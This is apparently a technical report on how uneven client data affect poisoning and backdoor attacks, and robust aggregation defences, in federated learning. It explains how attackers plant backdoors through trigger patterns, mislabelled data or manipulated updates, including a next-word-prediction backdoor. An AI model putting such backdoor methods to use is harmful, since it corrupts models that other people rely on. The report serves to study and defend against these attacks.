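# How uneven client data changes poisoning and backdoor attacks in federated learning

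## Federated training, poisoning and backdoors

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, called clients, without pooling that data. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in 2016 in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind tasks such as predicting the next word on a phone keyboard, where the training data would include everything a person types, even passwords.

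The server has to accept updates from clients it does not control, some of which may be malicious. Many defences look for updates that differ from the rest. But honest clients' updates differ too, because their data vary in class mix, kind of input, quality and amount. These differences affect both how well an attack works and how well a defence can detect it.

### One round of federated averaging

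Federated averaging (FedAvg), introduced by McMahan and colleagues, is still the usual starting point. Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server holds a global model with parameters $w_t$. For a neural network, these are a long list of numbers (1,663,370 in one of the small image classifiers McMahan and colleagues trained). The server sends the current model to a random subset $S_t$ of the clients.

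Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ samples, splits them into small batches. For each batch it shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch. After a few passes over its data it has a model of its own, and it sends back the difference $\Delta_k$ between that model and $w_t$. The server then adds the weighted average of these updates to the global model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

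So a client with 900 samples counts nine times as much as a client with 100. This weighting makes every sample count equally in the training objective, whichever client holds it. But the server relies on each client to report its own $n_k$. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a malicious client can gain influence by lying about the size of its dataset. Some security experiments drop the weights and count every selected client equally, which matters a good deal when studying the effects of unequal data volumes.

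McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of separately trained networks produces a usable model. They trained two digit classifiers on separate samples of 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect by starting all clients in a round from the same global model. Both samples were random draws from one pool, however, so this test is weak evidence about clients whose data differ. The researchers also tested uneven splits and found that FedAvg still worked, but they treated corrupted updates as outside the scope of the work.

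### Why the server cannot inspect the data

Federated learning is used so that training data never reach the server, but the updates sent to the server can also reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one parameter per word, where the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words the user entered. Designers of federated systems therefore added secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the combined update but no individual contribution.

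Secure aggregation protects attackers as well as honest clients. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observed that it prevents the server from detecting an anomalous update or tracing it to its sender. The frameworks they examined also did not verify that clients had trained as instructed.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, listed the features of fourteen federated learning platforms. More than half of the industrial ones do not use secure aggregation, so a server running them could in principle examine each update. Yet the researchers found no defence against poisoning in eleven of the fourteen. Deployed platforms lag well behind the research on defences, most of which assumes a server that can see individual updates and is willing to act on them.

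### Poisoning the data or the update

Poisoning is an attempt to corrupt the trained model through a client's contributions. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data on the clients it controls, for instance by changing labels, and those clients then train normally. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update directly, so the update need not correspond to training on any dataset.

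Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, rank attackers by what they can do. The weakest can change a client's data once, before training begins. A stronger attacker can read the current global model and alter the data in every round. A still stronger one can run arbitrary code in place of local training. The strongest can also break the rules of the secure aggregation protocol, and Pillutla and colleagues call only this attacker Byzantine. Chen and colleagues instead use the word for attacks that degrade the whole model. In most of the theory, a Byzantine client is one that may send any update, which is the sense that matters for the robust rules described below.

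Model poisoning can be much stronger than data poisoning. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to get the attacker's chosen word half the time with model poisoning, and 400 with data poisoning. This is likely because a client that trains honestly on bad data sends an update of ordinary size, which is diluted when it is averaged with many good ones. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of the field, cites experiments in which mislabelled data had little effect for this reason. A client that controls its own update can compensate for the dilution.

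The experiments behind attack figures like these often guarantee the attacker a fixed number of places in every round, whereas a real server picks clients at random. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the server selects 10 of 100 clients per round. An attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four malicious clients in a round. Results obtained with guaranteed places are therefore better read as close to a worst case than as a forecast.

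### Untargeted attacks and backdoors

Attackers also differ in their goals. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy, and anyone who tests the model can see the damage if the attack works. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tries to make the model give a chosen wrong answer on inputs with a certain feature and behave normally on everything else, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack. Either goal can be pursued through the data or the update, and many backdoor attacks use both.

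The trigger for a backdoor may be an artificial pattern, such as a small square in one corner of an image. The attacker adds the pattern to training images and gives them the label it wants. To exploit the backdoor later, someone has to add the same pattern to the input. A semantic backdoor is triggered by a feature that already occurs in unmodified inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the examples of an image classifier that labels every purple car a bird and a car's road-sign recogniser that mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. They regard semantic backdoors as more powerful because nobody has to tamper with the digital image.

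A semantic backdoor is also more vulnerable to the data honest clients hold. If some of them have correctly labelled photographs of purple cars, their updates counteract the backdoor in every round. Nguyen and colleagues consider this dilution the biggest limitation of attacks that use such features. Honest clients are unlikely to hold images with the attacker's artificial square in the corner. The distribution of a feature across clients can therefore affect an attack even without a defence.

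### Measures of attack and defence

Two numbers describe a backdoor attack. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the backdoor feature that receive the attacker's chosen label. If $D_b$ is the set of those inputs, $f$ the trained model and $\tau$ the chosen label, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in D_b : f(x) = \tau\}|}{|D_b|}$$

Some papers call the same quantity backdoor accuracy. Main accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. A backdoor attacker needs both numbers to be high. For an untargeted attack, only main accuracy matters, and researchers usually measure the damage by how far it falls.

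The round in which researchers measure an attack's success also matters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round, reasoning that even a temporary security hole is dangerous. Chen and colleagues found that attack performance is much less stable under practical settings, and they argue that a figure from the final round alone is not enough. Differences in success rates between papers may partly reflect this choice.

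A detection defence tries to identify malicious updates and drop them before the server aggregates the rest. It needs measures of its own:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{true negative rate} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of malicious clients the detector flags and $FN$ is the number it misses, while $TN$ is the number of honest clients it does not flag and $FP$ is the number it does. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are malicious and a detector flags 40 clients, 27 of them correctly. Its true positive rate is 27/30, or 90%. Its true negative rate is 57/70, or about 81%, so nearly a fifth of the honest clients no longer contribute to the model.

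These are the standard definitions, and *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoor detection under uneven data, uses them. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives a different formula for the true positive rate, $TP/(TP+FP)$. This is the share of flagged clients that are malicious, usually called precision, and it is 67.5% in the example. Detection figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula. Even a true positive rate of 90% may be too low to stop a backdoor. Ye and colleagues found that detectors generally had to catch more than 95% of malicious clients, because the ones they missed were enough to plant it.

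### The standard robust rules

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single client that can send any update can force any fixed weighted average, including a plain average, to whatever value it chooses. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a calculation that limits the influence of outlying updates.

A toy case with one parameter shows how the common aggregation rules behave. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a malicious one sends 100. The average of the honest values is 1.075, while the plain average of all five is 20.86.

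- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, here 1.1.
- The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages what is left. With one value cut from each end it gives about 1.13. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both this rule and the median.
- Krum, the proposal of Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the submitted updates unchanged. With $n$ clients, of which up to $f$ are Byzantine, it gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and picks the lowest. Here that is 1.0.
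- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. With a single parameter it coincides with the ordinary median. Pillutla and colleagues showed how to approximate it under secure aggregation, at about three times the communication cost.
- Centred clipping starts from a reference point, normally the previous round's result, and shortens any update that lies further from it than a set radius before averaging. From a reference of 1.0 with a radius of 0.5 it gives 1.16. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) introduced it in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*.

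All five land near the honest average because the honest values sit close together. The original guarantees assume this kind of similarity. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, and Yin and colleagues assume the same of the data points on every machine. Karimireddy and colleagues bound the expected squared distance between any two honest updates $x_i$ and $x_j$, requiring $\mathbb{E}\|x_i - x_j\|^2 \le \rho^2$ for some $\rho$. The error that their definition of a robust rule allows grows in proportion to $\rho^2$, so the guarantee weakens as honest clients' updates grow further apart. Detection defences rely on a similar assumption. Ye and colleagues describe their key insight as the belief that honest clients cluster densely and malicious ones fall outside the cluster.

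An attacker can exploit the rules even when the assumption holds, because a malicious update need not be an obvious outlier. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that such updates can degrade the model while keeping plausible values, distances and directions. When the assumption fails, exploiting the rules is far easier. Had the four honest clients sent −4, 0.9, 1.1 and 6, a malicious 6.5 would have looked normal beside the honest 6, and the −4 would have looked like the attack. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note more generally in *Fixing by Mixing* that with uneven data a server can hardly distinguish a Byzantine machine from an honest outlier.

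Uneven data are normal in federated learning. McMahan and colleagues named them as a defining characteristic of the setting in the paper that introduced it, a year before Krum was published. This report examines how attacks and defences change when honest clients' updates lie far apart because their data differ.

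## The kinds of data difference and how experiments create them

Honest clients' data can differ, for example, because a hospital sees an unusual mix of diseases, uses an unusual scanner, keeps careless records or has few patients. Researchers usually call all of these differences non-IID, meaning that the client datasets are not independent samples from one common distribution. The term is loose, since a small hospital's patients may come from the same distribution as a large one's. A result for one kind of difference may not hold for another.

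### Four skews

Write $P_i(x, y)$ for the distribution from which client $i$'s samples come, where $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its label. It can be factored in two ways:

$$P_i(x,y) = P_i(y)\,P_i(x \mid y) = P_i(x)\,P_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the mix of classes and $P(x \mid y)$ describes what members of each class look like. $P(x)$ is the mix of inputs and $P(y \mid x)$ is the rule linking an input to its label. Ye, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, distinguish four skews. (They are a different group from Ye and colleagues, who wrote *Breaking the Illusion*.)

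| Skew | What differs between clients | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The class mix, $P(y)$ | The look of each class, $P(x \mid y)$ | People write down different digits |
| Feature | The inputs, $P(x)$ | The labelling rule, $P(y \mid x)$ | People write the same digit in different styles |
| Quality | The share of wrong labels, or the noise in the inputs | The true answers | One client has untrained annotators or a bad camera |
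| Quantity | The number of samples | The whole distribution, $P(x,y)$ | A large hospital and a small clinic |

*Advances in Robust Federated Learning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four names and adds a fifth, distribution skew, for any difference in $P(x,y)$. Its example is an uneven division of classes, which most other researchers would call label skew.

Neither survey gives a formula for quality skew, probably because nothing in $P(x,y)$ marks a label as wrong. Wrong labels appear only as a change in $P(y \mid x)$. If a client mislabels 20% of its images at random in a ten-class task, a picture of a cat is labeled "cat" 80% of the time and given each of the other nine labels about 2.2% of the time. But $P(y \mid x)$ also changes when careful annotators disagree, which Ye, Fang and colleagues classify as "label preference skew", a type of label skew. Telling the two apart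 requires knowing that a right answer exists and what it is. An attacker who flips labels also changes $P(y \mid x)$, and a server that sees only updates doesn't have the right answers.

In *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, Li, Diao and colleagues (2021) left differences in $P(y \mid x)$ out of their benchmark, on the grounds that most federated learning assumes the clients are learning a common rule. Most of the recipes described below come from that benchmark. Ye and colleagues used the same recipes to test backdoor defences and also left out differences in $P(y \mid x)$, so their tests cover label, feature and quantity skew but not wrong labels.

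### Hard cases

Feature skew often brings label skew with it. *On the Impact of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Environments* (Milasheuski, Barbieri and colleagues, 2024) divided 5,110 patient records among six simulated hospitals by age to predict strokes. Age correlates with stroke, so the hospitals ended up with different stroke rates too, which is hard to avoid when the skewed feature is related to the label. Suppose that 2% of patients under 60 and 10% of older patients have a stroke, whichever hospital they attend. A hospital where 80% of patients are under 60 then has a stroke rate of 3.6%, and a hospital where 20% are under 60 has a rate of 8.4%. $P(y \mid x)$ is the same at both hospitals, as feature skew requires, but $P(y)$ differs because $P(x)$ does.

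Cutting the age range into six equal intervals also made the hospitals unequal in size, so a single "feature" split contained three skews. When patients were instead split by body mass index, which correlates only weakly with stroke in these records, and every hospital received the same number, the data were nearly identical across hospitals. After 50 rounds, FedAvg reached 78.5% accuracy on that split and 57.2% on the split by age intervals. Both splits count as feature skew, so the term is a poor guide to how much accuracy will drop.

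Added pixel noise also has no agreed category. Li and colleagues add random noise to images and call the result feature skew, and Ye and colleagues follow them. Ye, Fang and colleagues put noisy inputs under quality skew. *An Experimental Study of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Methods* (Qu, Balachandar and Rubin, 2021) uses a third name, imaging acquisition skew, for a group that includes noise, motion blur, low resolution and differences between makes of scanner.

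A sensible test is whether the noise makes the right label harder to infer. If it does not, only $P(x)$ has changed. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) created feature skew in two ways, by adding noise and by moving unaltered records between clients. On Physionet, a table of measurements from heart recordings, the heaviest noise cut the accuracy of a model trained on all the data in one place from 63.7% to 29.0%. That model had no clients, so the loss came from damage to the data, not from differences between clients. Moving records until the clients' data were equally far apart on the researchers' measure lowered the federated model's accuracy by little more than one percentage point. On photographs, even the heaviest noise made almost no difference. The same method of adding noise therefore produced feature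 skew on photographs and something much closer to quality skew on medical measurements.

Pure quantity skew leaves every client with the same $P(x,y)$, so the data are still identically distributed, but small samples differ by chance. A client that draws 20 images at random from ten equally common classes will miss 1.2 of the classes on average, while a client that draws 500 will almost certainly have all ten. A very small client's update can therefore look like the product of label skew even when the experimenters introduced none.

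### Recipes for making clients differ

Experimenters usually start with a public dataset and divide it among simulated clients. Li and colleagues defend this practice because privacy rules make real federated data hard to obtain, and because researchers cannot adjust the number of clients or the degree of skew in such data. They concede that artificial splits may not capture real distributions.

The simplest method limits each client to $k$ classes, written #C = $k$. McMahan and colleagues used a version with two classes per client in the original FedAvg experiments. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that many of these studies use, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With 100 clients and $k = 2$, if each class is divided equally among 20 clients, every client receives 250 images of each of its two classes and none of the other eight.

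Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, turned this class limit into a score, the Heterogeneity Index:

$$HI(c) = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C_{max}-1}$$

Here $c$ is the maximum number of classes per client and $C_{max}$ is the number in the dataset. The index runs from 0, when clients may hold every class, to 1, when each holds only one. With 10 classes in the dataset, a maximum of 3 per client gives $1 - 2/9$, or about 0.78, and a maximum of 2 gives 0.89. The index is easy to calculate but crude. If each client held 491 images of one class and a single image of each of the other nine, the index would be 0. If all clients held the same three classes in the same proportions, it would be 0.78 even though their class distributions were identical.

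Dirichlet splits avoid the sharp cut-off between having a class and not having it. For each class, the experimenter draws a random set of shares $p_1, \dots, p_M$, one for each of the $M$ clients, from the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is

$$\text{Dir}(p_1,\dots,p_M \mid \alpha) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{M} p_i^{\alpha-1}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = 1$$

At $\alpha = 1$ every possible division is equally likely. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density rises as shares approach zero, so a few clients get most of a class and the rest get very little. When $\alpha$ is large, the shares cluster around $1/M$. The standard deviation of a share divided by its mean is $\sqrt{(M-1)/(M\alpha+1)}$. In the CIFAR-10 example with 100 clients, each client gets 50 images of a class on average. The standard deviation is about 5 images at $\alpha = 100$, 70 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 150 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Ye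 and colleagues regard Dir(0.1) as highly uneven by practical standards and Dir(0.5) as moderate.

This recipe also makes the total number of images vary between clients, because the experimenter draws the shares separately for each class. At $\alpha = 0.1$ a client in the example has 500 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 470. An experiment on "label skew" with Dir(0.1) therefore also includes quantity skew, unless the researchers equalise the totals, as Milasheuski and colleagues did.

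The value of $\alpha$ is also only a setting. It does not measure how different the resulting clients are. Jimenez and colleagues propose reporting the Hellinger distance between clients' class mixes instead:

$$HD(P_1, P_2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{y}\left(\sqrt{P_1(y)} - \sqrt{P_2(y)}\right)^2}$$

The distance between two clients is 0 if their class mixes are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. If one client's data is half cats and half dogs, and another's is half dogs and half ships, the distance is about 0.71. With CIFAR-10 and 30 clients, Jimenez and colleagues had to lower $\alpha$ to 0.03 to get a distance of 0.9.

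The common method for creating feature skew is Gau($\sigma$). The experimenter divides the images evenly and at random, then adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma \cdot i/M$ to the images of client $i$ out of $M$. Ye and colleagues define this size as the standard deviation. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100 clients, client 1 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, client 50 gets 0.05 and client 100 gets 0.1. Li and colleagues define the same expression as the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Under their definition, client 100 gets a standard deviation of about 0.32 and client 1 gets about 0.03, roughly 32 times what client 1 gets under the first definition. Two papers that both report Gau(0.1) may therefore have added noticeably different amounts of noise.

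Handwriting gives a more natural kind of feature skew, because people differ in slant and stroke width. FEMNIST, part of the LEAF benchmark of naturally divided data, groups handwritten characters by writer, so each writer could serve as one client. But Li and colleagues, and later Ye and colleagues, divide the writers evenly among a fixed number of clients. If 1,000 writers are divided among ten clients, each client holds the handwriting of 100 people, and most personal differences average out. Splitting by writer also creates some label skew. Zawad and colleagues give LEAF's own division of the 62-class version a Heterogeneity Index of 0.2, which corresponds to a maximum of about 50 classes per client.

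To create quantity skew, experimenters draw a single set of client shares from a Dirichlet distribution and divide the whole dataset at random in those proportions. This method is called qDir($\alpha$). With 50,000 images, 100 clients and $\alpha = 0.5$, the average client has 500 images, but about one client in nine has fewer than ten, and two or three have more than 2,500. Jimenez and colleagues set a minimum size to avoid nearly empty clients, which also removes the clients most likely to produce odd updates.

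Natural splits group records by where they came from. Ye and colleagues divide LOAN, a table of loan applications and their outcomes, by the applicant's US state to get 51 clients, which differ in size and in the kinds of applicant. Li and colleagues found that ten users in Criteo, a dataset of clicks on online advertisements, differed in both their number of records and their share of clicks. FLamby, a collection of medical datasets, uses hospitals as clients. Natural splits are more believable than artificial ones, but it is hard to tell which of their skews caused a given result.

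### What skew does when nobody attacks

An attack experiment needs a baseline without the attack, because uneven data alone can lower accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this to drift. Each client's local training moves the model towards parameters that suit its own data, and when the data differ, the average of those parameters can be far from the ones that suit all clients together. More local training in each round increases the drift.

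Jimenez and colleagues report the most systematic figures, from models trained on four datasets with 30 honest clients. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and Covtype is a table of forest types. The results below are FedAvg's percentage accuracy at the most uneven setting for each kind of data difference. "Moved records" means feature skew created without altering any data.

| Dataset | Even split | Label skew | Feature skew, noise | Feature skew, moved records | Quantity skew |
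|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.1 | 43.2 | 65.8 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.7 | 80.4 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| Physionet | 58.0 | 41.4 | 29.4 | 56.5 | 64.2 |
| Covtype | 95.0 | 59.1 | 50.0 | 93.3 | 90.7 |

Label skew seriously reduced accuracy on all four datasets, but not in proportion to its degree. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.4% at a Hellinger distance of 0.5, 58.9% at 0.75 and 43.2% at 0.9. Skew also slowed training. FedAvg needed 5 rounds to reach 90% of its best accuracy on the even split, and 15 at a distance of 0.9. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, had already found that accuracy could fall by up to about 55% when each client held a single class.

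Jimenez and colleagues conclude that quantity skew does not affect the final model. That holds for the two image datasets but is too strong for the two tabular ones. Accuracy fell by about four points on Covtype and rose by six on Physionet. The Physionet result is close to the 63.7% the model reached with centralised training, perhaps because federated training resembles centralised training when a few clients hold most of the records. They also tested quantity skew only up to 0.17 on their distance measure, compared with 0.9 for label and feature skew. The two scales may not be comparable, but the finding should not be extended to the most uneven splits.

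Other studies mostly agree that FedAvg handles unequal dataset sizes well. In a test with ten clients, Li and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy, which they attributed to weighting by sample count. Two algorithms designed for uneven data, SCAFFOLD and FedNova, did much worse than FedAvg under the same quantity skew. Qu and colleagues simulated four hospitals and found that FedAvg was unaffected, while a method that gave every hospital's gradients equal weight lost 7% of its accuracy on brain scans. Weighting the gradients by sample count recovered most of the lost accuracy. Quantity skew may therefore reduce accuracy in security experiments that weight all clients equally, even where it would not affect FedAvg.

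Combining skews lowers accuracy somewhat further. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured 68.2% accuracy with label skew alone, 68.9% with noise alone and 66.1% with both, against 70.4% on an even split. They also found that accuracy fluctuated from round to round when only 10 of 100 clients took part in each. A drop in a particular round may therefore be due to an attack or just to the server picking ten unrepresentative clients, so an attacked run is informative only when compared with an honest run on the same split.

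### How realistic the usual attack settings are

A typical attack experiment uses small images and tens to hundreds of clients of roughly equal size, 10% to 50% of them malicious. Label skew is the only deliberate difference between the clients. Ye and colleagues are unusual in testing several kinds of skew. By default, they simulate 100 clients, make 30% of them malicious, and have the server pick 25 clients per round. Zawad and colleagues use 50 to 200 clients, depending on the dataset, and make half of the clients in each round malicious.

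Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that such shares are far too high for systems that run on phones. Gboard, Google's keyboard app, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million devices. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. Earlier work on untargeted attacks had assumed 20% to 50%. Their argument is mainly about cost, since an attacker would have to buy or hijack the devices, evade security software and keep malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone able to do that could make more money from bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit share, but would probably control the server as well.

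At these limits, the damage was modest, though not always negligible. Under plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4% to 81.4%, and model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%. On CIFAR-10, the same attacks lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% and 82.9%, respectively. With simple robust aggregation rules, even 1% of clients being malicious usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

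These limits are based on published surveys and discussions with practitioners, not on counts of compromised phones. They assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts, so they don't apply if an attacker can easily register clients. They are also for untargeted attacks, and a backdoor may need fewer clients. The word-prediction backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 0.01% of participants with model poisoning, which equals the limit for that method, and 0.5% with data poisoning, which is five times the limit for that method.

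When the clients are institutions, a single attacker can be a large share of them, such as 10% in a group of ten banks. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning ineffective in such small groups, even when the server used plain averaging. They consider model poisoning unlikely there because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software. That is a judgement about how institutions behave, and a dishonest insider would get around both protections.

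The usual shares of malicious clients are therefore plausible for a small consortium but very implausible for a billion phones. A simulation with 100 clients cannot represent the second case, because one malicious client is 1% of the total, ten times the limit for data poisoning. The number of attackers per round also differs greatly. If 30% of clients are malicious and the server picks 25 per round, a round includes seven or eight attackers on average. If 0.1% are malicious and the server picks 50 from a large population, about 95% of rounds include no attackers.

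High shares of malicious clients are still useful for stress-testing a defence, and comparing an even and an uneven split under the same attack can show whether skew raises or lowers the attack's success rate. The absolute success rates are not forecasts for phone networks. High shares also obscure how many honest clients a detector would wrongly drop. If one client in 1,000 is malicious, a detector with a true negative rate of 95% would drop about 50 honest clients for the one attacker it might catch. If the data are uneven, those 50 are likely to be the clients with the most unusual data.

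## Why disagreement among honest clients weakens robust averaging

Suppose nine clients, seven honest and two malicious, each send the server one number, and the server has to estimate the average of the honest ones. If the honest values are 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1.1 and 1.1, their mean is 1. If both attackers send −10, the mean of all nine values falls to −1.44, but the median stays at 1.

If the honest values are instead −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, their mean is still 1, but the same two attackers pull the median to 0. They can do this by sending −10 or a less conspicuous value such as −2, which an honest client also sent. When both send −2, the plain average of all nine values is 0.33, which is closer to the honest mean than the median is. Krum does worse still and returns −1, because three of the nine values are at −2. If the attackers had sent −10, Krum would have returned 0, 1 or 2, which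 tie for the best score.

With two attackers among nine clients, the median lies between the third and fifth smallest honest values, whatever the attackers send. In the first case both of those values are 1, so the attackers cannot move the median. In the second they are 0 and 2, so the spread of the honest values lets the attackers move the median anywhere in that range.

### Gradient dissimilarity

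Real updates are long vectors, and most of the theory describes them through gradients. Let $L_i(w)$ be the loss, or average error, of a model with parameters $w$ on the data of client $i$. Its gradient $\nabla L_i(w)$ lists how steeply the loss rises with each parameter, and a client that takes one training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let $H$ be the set of honest clients and $L_H$ the average of their losses. The simplest measure of disagreement is a bound $G^2$ on the variance of the honest gradients:

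$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 \quad \text{for every } w$$

If the numbers in the example were gradients, this variance would be about 0.006 in the first case and 4 in the second.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that some very simple problems have no finite $G$. They give an example with one parameter and two honest clients, whose gradients are $w$ and 0. The mean is $w/2$ and the variance is $w^2/4$, which grows without limit as $w$ does. They therefore use a looser condition, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which lets the disagreement grow with the average gradient:

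$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla L_H(w)\|^2$$

The two-client example satisfies this with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$. The average gradient is zero at the best model for the honest clients as a group, so $G$ limits the disagreement that remains there. $B$ limits how fast disagreement grows away from that model. Disagreement counts in the same way whether it comes from label skew, feature skew or chance differences between small samples.

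### What makes a rule robust

Several definitions of a robust rule are in use, and most recent theory has settled on one from *Fixing by Mixing*. Suppose the server receives $n$ updates and guards against up to $f$ malicious ones. A rule $F$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ updates, which could be the honest ones,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \kappa\, V_S$$

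where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$ and $V_S$ is their variance, the mean squared distance from that average. The squared error can be at most $\kappa$ times the honest variance. If the honest updates are identical, the rule has to return their exact value.

No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.4 for two attackers among nine clients. Even a rule with this minimum coefficient could be off by up to 0.05 with the tightly grouped values and by up to 1.26 with the scattered ones. Common rules have higher proven coefficients. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists $4(1 + f/(n-2f))^2$ for the geometric median, which is 7.84 here. That coefficient covers the worst inputs, and in the example above the median's squared error was only a quarter of the honest variance.

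### Lower bounds and the breakdown point

A bad estimate in one round might not matter if later rounds corrected it. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that in general they cannot. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of malicious clients, and let the honest gradients satisfy the simpler condition with bound $G^2$. For any training algorithm, there are client losses for which the final model $\hat{w}$ satisfies

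$$\mathbb{E}[L_H(\hat{w}) - \min L_H] \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta G^2}{\mu}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\nabla L_H(\hat{w})\|^2 \ge \Omega(\delta G^2)$$

Here $\Omega$ means "at least a fixed constant times", and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards from its minimum. Longer training does not lower the floor. It disappears only if there are no attackers or the honest gradients are identical.

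Allouah and colleagues extended the result to (G, B)-dissimilarity. An algorithm can guarantee a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the honest minimum only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(n-(2+B^2)f\bigr)}$$

The first condition gives the breakdown point, the share of malicious clients at which any guarantee becomes impossible. It is the familiar one half when $B = 0$ and falls to one quarter when $B^2 = 2$. The error also rises steeply before the guarantee fails. If 20% of clients are malicious, the factor multiplying $G^2/8\mu$ is 0.33 at $B = 0$, 1 at $B^2 = 2$ and 2 at $B^2 = 2.5$, and no guarantee is possible at $B^2 = 3$.

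These limits can nearly be reached. When the server runs gradient descent with a rule of coefficient $\kappa$, and $\kappa B^2 < 1$, the average squared gradient settles at no more than $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. With the smallest possible $\kappa$, $f/(n-2f)$, this bound becomes $fG^2/(n-(2+B^2)f)$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, showed that the bound in $\kappa$ is also tight for less accurate rules, so a server using one cannot count on doing better than its coefficient implies.

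An experiment by Allouah and colleagues is consistent with a lower breakdown point. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a single class, and one to nine attackers who reversed their updates. They tried four robust rules, each after a step that mixes every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed to converge once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients. That threshold would match $B^2 = 2$, but the rules were imperfect, so they may account for some of the gap between a quarter and one half.

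The bounds describe the worst case. They show that some set of client losses produces the error, but the error on a particular uneven dataset may be much smaller. The same researchers found that robust training succeeded in a regression task with three attackers and seven honest clients holding one data point each.

### Why no rule can tell the difference

The argument for the lower bounds compares two situations in which the server receives the same messages. In the earlier example, there are nine clients, two of them malicious, and the model has one parameter. Two of the nine send messages that fit data for which the best parameter is 1, while the other seven send messages that fit data for which it is 0.

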